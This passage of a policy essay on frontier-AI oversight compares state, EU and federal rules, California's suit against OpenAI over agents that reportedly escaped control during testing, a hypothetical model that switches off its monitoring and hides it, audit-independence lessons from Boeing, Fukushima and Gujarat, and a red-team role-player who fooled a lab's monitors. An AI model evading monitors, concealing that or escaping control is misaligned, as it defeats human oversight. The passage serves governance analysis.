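The bill would bar states from imposing their own requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets in their summary, so Illinois' audits might never begin. One set of rules is simpler for developers than three, but the change is worthwhile for the public only if the federal government enforces its rules, because states could no longer fill the gap with new laws. State attorneys general could, however, opt in to receive reports and enforce the bill's main duties.

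In September, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Late that November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals. A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That would help an authority that orders a company to stop a model, because the company might otherwise have no reliable way to comply.

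### California's lawsuit and the case for acting earlier

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach without relying on SB 53, using two much older kinds of law that apply to any business. The first claim is unfair competition, including misleading statements about how safely OpenAI develops and tests its models. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

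Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and filed the suit on November 16. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

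The civil penalty is small. At $2,500 per violation, it would total $200,000 for each defendant if a court counted each of 80 episodes as one violation. A court might count differently, for example by each misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more, but the court would have to calculate them.

A court order could matter more than either sum. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments. Punishment for one incident could lead to continuing supervision if the judge grants an order specific enough that compliance can be checked.

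CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI's conduct is not lawful just because other companies have the same problem, but lawsuits are limited in that an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google. A statute could require secure testing from all of them.

An advantage of a lawsuit is that the state must prove its case before a judge and the company can challenge the evidence. But it starts late. California sued four months after the breach and still could not say how much had gone wrong, which Bonta blames on OpenAI's lack of transparency, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an AI model contributed to a biological attack, a later order to improve safety testing would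 not help the people already killed.

Prior approval avoids that delay because the developer has to satisfy an outside body before going ahead. However, requiring approval for releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. Preventing it would have required an authority to approve the testing environment or make the company show that the models could not leave it. Rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs work roughly like this, setting conditions on the laboratory as well as on what it sells.

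Requiring approval for every experiment would be impractical when a developer runs thousands a week. An authority could instead approve a standard environment and require a new review only when a model was much better at hacking or the company weakened a safeguard. Prior approval would still depend on monitoring to detect such changes, and monitoring is the power that current laws provide least.

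### A model used only inside the company

A hypothetical case illustrates the gaps in these laws. In March 2028 a developer finds that a model has switched off its monitoring program and hidden this from the engineers who use it. Nobody has been hurt. The developer has not released this model but sells others in Europe, and the company is large enough to meet every threshold in the table. Congress has not replaced the state laws.

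In California, the developer must decide whether the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it does, the developer has 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If the developer decides otherwise, the episode may appear only in a later summary of risks from internal use, perhaps as a single sentence. SB 53 gives no official the right to examine the model. The attorney general could subpoena records if he had reason to investigate, and an employee on the safety team could give him that reason without losing legal protection. Only a court could order the developer to stop using the model.

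In Illinois, the auditor may learn of the episode at the next annual audit, which could be months away. The auditor will check compliance, so a company that followed its own poor plan might still receive a good report. SB 315 gives the auditor no power to turn the model off. The published summary might mention the problem but may not include enough detail for readers to judge how serious it was.

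In the EU, the AI Act may not apply at all, because its preamble exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the engineers use the model to build products the company sells in Europe, the AI Office could argue that it is essential, and the developer could answer that this is still research and development. Even if the Office won, the developer might have nothing to report yet, because the act defines a serious incident mainly by harm, such as death or damage to property.

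If the act applies, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, which neither state can do under its AI law. The Commission's strongest power, to withdraw or recall a model from the European market, is of little use here because this model was never on that market. The Commission would have to rely on its power to require the developer to reduce the risk, and on fines if the developer refused.

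Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report a loss of control to the Commerce Department, and a licensed verifier could look at the records at once. The secretary could suspend internal use if the danger was catastrophic and imminent. If the danger was serious but not imminent, the developer would keep running the model while working on a fix.

### Private auditors or a public regulator

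The FRONTIER Act and the laws in Illinois and California rely heavily on private auditors. Supporters argue that AI changes faster than a legislature can rewrite testing rules. In the system Fathom describes, the law sets the goal, competing auditors improve their methods, and the government revokes the licence of any whose work fails. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor could lose its licence if a model it had approved later proved inadequately safe, unless the auditor had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair. This would give auditors a strong reason to report the problems they notice.

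Private groups can also develop new testing methods. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure enclave. According to MINT Lab, Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's weights. The test used a small model on a single chip, Google's own services helped verify the enclave, and nobody published a safety score. The test is still useful evidence against the claim that a developer can't obey an access law without giving away its secrets.

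Legal requirements can make audits worse, however. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both auditor laws, thinks strong requirements can prevent tests that companies run for show. Both may be right, because a vague duty to obtain an audit lets companies get by with a superficial one, while a duty to let an auditor choose random records is harder to satisfy with paperwork. Auditors hired by the companies they audit also have conflicts of interest, which licensing rules would need to control.

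A public regulator answers to elected officials and has powers that no private company should have, such as compelling testimony and closing a project. The AI Office can also choose which developer to examine and compare what several of them say. A private auditor usually sees only its clients, and confidentiality may prevent it from telling one client what it learned from another.

A regulator whose government depends on the AI industry for revenue may find it hard to stop that industry's most profitable product. An August report found that companies in California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times notes that the investment helped turn a large state budget deficit into a surplus, though California still sued OpenAI.

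The two approaches work best together if private auditors examine companies and a public authority keeps the power to inspect, punish and stop those companies. An auditor who finds a serious fault must be free to report it to the authority without the client's permission, and the authority must be able to act before the fault becomes an emergency. The FRONTIER Act meets the first condition only for imminent catastrophes, which the verifier has to refer to the authority, and largely leaves the second to future rules. The authority also needs enough experts of its own to understand auditors' work and question an auditor who finds nothing wrong.

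## Who chooses, pays and staffs the overseer

Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire the private verifier that judges whether its models are safe enough. The verifier could read any record and ask the government to stop a model, but it would have a reason not to use these powers, because it would want the developer to hire it again.

### Independence and capture

An overseer lacks independence of appointment if the company it oversees can choose or dismiss it. It lacks financial independence if its income depends on the company or on what the overseer reports. Its staff lack career independence if they own the company's shares or hope to work there. An overseer has independence of judgement if it reaches its own conclusions, including those the company will dislike.

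Who pays an overseer doesn't fully determine how independent it is. An official on a government salary may share a company's outlook because her friends work there, while an auditor paid by the company can risk annoying it if he has fifty other clients.

A captured overseer serves the interests of those it oversees, as critics said of the congressional committee on atomic energy. Capture is easy to confuse with incompetence or a lack of staff, because all three can lead an overseer to approve something unsafe. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch 99 percent of attempted sabotage, but its own records show 60 percent. An understaffed evaluator never opens the records, and an incompetent one misreads them. A captured evaluator understands them but leaves the 60 percent figure out of its report.

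An outsider who sees only the report can't tell these cases apart, because the company looks better than it should in all of them. The overseer's response after somebody points out the fault is more revealing. More staff or better training would help an evaluator that had missed the fault, but not a captured evaluator, which already knew about it.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs, but it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees, who represent the regulator while the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing employees did this work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings.

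The US House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, described a simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

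The FAA's engineers could not object to a test result that nobody had shown them, so a lack of information explains that part of the failure. But the committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing on other safety questions against their own experts' advice. Those managers had the facts, so capture is a more plausible explanation for their decisions.

A reasonable defence of delegation is that Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the FAA would have needed a far larger staff to do all the work itself. Congress kept the system but passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve each employee who represents the agency. The METR researchers at Anthropic are in a better position than Boeing's representatives were, because METR pays them even though they work at Anthropic's desks.

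### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The agency responsible for nuclear safety belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made, and it blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator.

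According to the commission, the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of electricity. The agency also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave it no specific instructions. A separate government safety commission had earlier told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification.

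The parliamentary commission also criticised the regulators' lack of expertise. Officials moved regularly between posts, so few stayed long enough to learn as much as the companies' engineers. A regulator that can't do its own analysis tends to rely on the company's and may come to share its conclusions, so a lack of expertise can lead to capture. In 2012 Japan created a new nuclear regulator outside the ministry and restricted its staff from returning to the parts of government that promote nuclear power.

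The American government's testing centre for AI is in a similar position to the old Japanese agency because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Its staff may find it hard to recommend stopping a product that their department wants exported, though this arrangement doesn't show that the centre is captured.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Inquiries into disasters can show that an overseer was too close to a company, but not what would have happened if someone else had chosen and paid the overseer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent a report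 to the state's pollution regulator.

Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who cheated. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

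The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, so the fee covered the work and did not depend on the result.
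- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

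Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges secretly check factories under the old system. The table compares the two groups. The first two rows cover airborne particles, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| | Factory chose and paid | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
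| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the particle limit, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. False readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than implausibly low ones. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

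Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. They reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, where the factory no longer chose or paid them and someone might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre behind the study, describes this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. But the original article reports that most of the drop was in water pollution, and that the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

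The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed either, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. The regulator usually threatened to close a factory or cut off its power when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but did so in under 10 percent of cases when the excess was small. Better audits made every factory more likely to be caught, but only the worst polluters faced a penalty large enough to make cleaning up worthwhile.

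The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors' readings rose abruptly when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unmonitored auditor could simply keep the money. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300.

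The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Still, Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015 because of the results. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, because it requires only a fund and someone to set the fees. Random assignment would be harder, because only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate frontier AI, and an evaluator who specialises in biological weapons can't replace one who specialises in deceptive models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all able to measure the same pollutants. AI evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than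 a year in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, such as financial auditing.

Back-checks worked because pollution can be measured in standard units by an accepted method. No instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer, so two competent, careful evaluators might disagree. But a second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same checkpoint, or reread a sample of the transcripts. The developer would have to give that team the same access as the first, without knowing in advance which work the team would check.

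Paying for accuracy is harder still, since nobody knows the right answer for a new model. To create some cases with a known answer, an overseer could plant a flaw in a model, as researchers do in auditing games. It could occasionally give such a model to an evaluator and reward the evaluator for finding the flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. Planted flaws would test both skill and honesty, though evaluators might become good at finding only the kinds of flaw that someone knows how to plant.

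The Gujarat regulator could also punish a factory by cutting off its electricity. If nobody can impose a serious penalty on an AI developer, more truthful audits may do much less to change its behaviour than they did to change the behaviour of the factories.

### Who selects and pays AI evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the organisations that examine them, and experts consider this a threat to independence, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. The choice can benefit a company even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose four evaluators differ in how much evidence they require before they call a model dangerous. If the company picks the one that requires the most, the public will get the most favourable of four opinions.

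In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter proposing changes that would reduce this problem. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they asked companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the companies' own safety staff. This would make it harder for a company to hide a strict opinion behind a lenient one.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially, but it pays Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, so Accenture gains when its clients adopt the model it is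 evaluating.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. Accenture's fee for the evaluation may matter less to it than the rest of its business with Anthropic, though nothing suggests that Accenture has overlooked anything.

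Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested in 2025 in Goodfire, one of the evaluators OpenAI chose. The investment gives Goodfire no reason to flatter OpenAI, but OpenAI could cite it to cast doubt on a harsh finding. Goodfire also hopes to sell its methods to AI developers, so OpenAI is a potential customer.

METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and has never taken funding from AI companies. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

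This is a stricter policy than most professional auditors follow, but it doesn't make METR fully independent of the companies, which give it large amounts of free computing credit. METR uses the credit for engineering and general research as well as evaluations, and a developer that withdrew it would raise METR's costs. Donors can have conflicts as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended some of METR's grants, distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The connection is remote, and nothing suggests that it has affected METR's findings.

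Apollo Research, by contrast, generally charges its clients the market price. It argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in more established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from organisations it expects to evaluate. These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular result, but the company can still decline to hire Apollo again. METR has no paid evaluation contracts to lose, but it relies on donors whose interests may change.

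Evaluators depend on developers for access even when developers don't pay them. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. METR admitted to a similar worry after the Hugging Face investigation. An unpaid evaluator can resist this pressure only if it is willing to lose access or if the law guarantees that access.

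### Shares, friendships and later jobs

Evaluators need people who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time after they leave. If a researcher joined an evaluator while holding $5 million of a developer's shares, a critical report just before the developer went public could cost her more than she earns in a decade.

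Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluations of that company. This is sensible, but it may exclude the people who know the company best. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. Readers can then treat the report with suspicion, but they can't tell how much the conflict changed it.

Social ties are harder to regulate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent, and that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit.

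The comparison is fair, and METR's openness about these ties doesn't remove them. But METR has published two findings that an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would probably have withheld, which is some evidence that its judgement is independent. In November it reported that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how fast AI development was accelerating. It has also described how one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had also had access to his notes.

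A subtler risk is that METR and Anthropic share assumptions, because many people in both organisations began working on AI out of concern that humans could lose control of it. An evaluator with that background will look hard for signs that a model deceives its makers, but may pay less attention to harms that neither group thinks about much. Choosing evaluators from different professions would help more than asking METR's staff to change who they socialise with.

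The prospect of a later job can also influence an evaluator. Under American law, a senior bank examiner who recently had lead responsibility for examining a bank cannot work for it for a year after leaving the government. An evaluation organization could put a similar cooling-off period in its employment contracts. But AI companies pay very well and the field is small, so a long ban might discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

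### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR with resident bank inspectors, and one way to test the comparison is to look at staffing. In June 2012 the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told the Senate that the agency had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase. The bank had about 260,000 employees, or roughly 4,000 per examiner. METR has six people at Anthropic, which employs several thousand.

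Gyges also calls METR too thinly staffed for its task. By headcount alone, though, METR covers Anthropic at least as densely as those examiners covered JPMorgan. But this comparison makes METR look better equipped than it is. Bank examiners can use established accounting rules and standardized reports, and they have thousands of colleagues elsewhere in the agency. METR has had to invent many of its measurements, and a single training run can produce more text than six people could read in their lifetimes. METR can use AI models to read this text, but the company it is examining may have made those models.

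Even 65 examiners with legal powers missed a great deal. In 2012 JPMorgan's traders in London lost more than $6 billion on complex bets. A Senate inquiry found that the bank left information about the bets out of its regular reports and that the examiners failed to follow up when data was missing. Working inside a bank can also make examiners too trusting. In 2009 a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, another bank supervisor, found that its own staff deferred too much to the banks they oversaw.

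The bank agency funds itself mainly through compulsory fees on the banks it supervises, an advantage METR could not easily copy. No single bank can cut the agency's budget by refusing to pay, but some banks were able to switch to a different regulator and take their fees with them.

### Proposals for choosing and paying overseers

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies contribute 0.05 percent of what they invest in general-purpose AI to a common fund. A company that invests $20 billion a year would contribute $10 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would have to rotate after a set period. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists supports pooling money from companies and governments. She compares AI companies paying evaluators directly to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis,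 when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted.

A pooled fund would weaken the link between one company's money and one evaluator's report. But Koivula and Tlaie want an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to start the fund, and the companies might all prefer evaluators who say little about internal deployment. Keeping the companies off the fund's board would reduce this problem. If contributions were voluntary, a company could also threaten to leave after a bad report, which a compulsory levy would prevent. Rotating evaluators also has a drawback, because a new evaluator has to spend months learning what the old one knew.

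A public body could assign the evaluators, as Gujarat's regulator does, so that the developer couldn't pick the most lenient one. However, a government could send a hostile evaluator to a company it dislikes, or a friendly one to a company from which it hopes to gain tax revenue or military advantage. Choosing at random from a published list would limit both kinds of abuse. The rules could also let the developer reject one candidate for a stated reason, such as a contract with a competitor, much as lawyers can challenge a juror.

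After Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Duflo and colleagues describe it as a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Its inspectors reread a selection of audits, as a kind of back-check. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. The board looks for risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the finding suggests that professional standards alone had not kept quality high.

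The accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's former staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An inspector of AI evaluators would need stricter rules on the jobs its staff can take after they leave, since an inspection is of little use if the evaluator knows in advance which work will be reviewed. It would also need agreed standards for a good evaluation, and Stanciuc notes that none exist yet. Without them, it could check whether an evaluator had conflicts of interest or made up results, but would struggle to judge whether the evaluation was thorough enough.

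Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, would give private organisations a larger role. As in the system Fathom describes, the government would set goals, licensed private regulators would compete to meet them, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a small pilot of a related idea, with up to five licensed verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

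Supporters expect private regulators to understand the technology better than officials do. AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay their regulators, so a regulator could attract business by being lenient. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness. Auditors competed on price until many audits were priced below the cost of honest measurement, even though the state could withdraw the auditors' certificates. Hadfield would answer that the government can revoke a private regulator's licence. But to know when to do so, the government would have to check the regulators' work, which requires some of the public expertise the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

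AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a developer's safety and has to pay for an accident, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and charge more for dangerous practices. Boiler inspection offers some precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV, Germany's best-known family of safety inspectors.

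Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and one explosion rarely harmed people far away. Neither is true of a catastrophe caused by AI. An insurer would also cap its payouts. With a $1 billion cap, it would lose as much in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance would need strong liability laws, because a developer that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it. Insurance could still improve oversight of common and traceable harms, such as an AI agent that damages a customer's systems.
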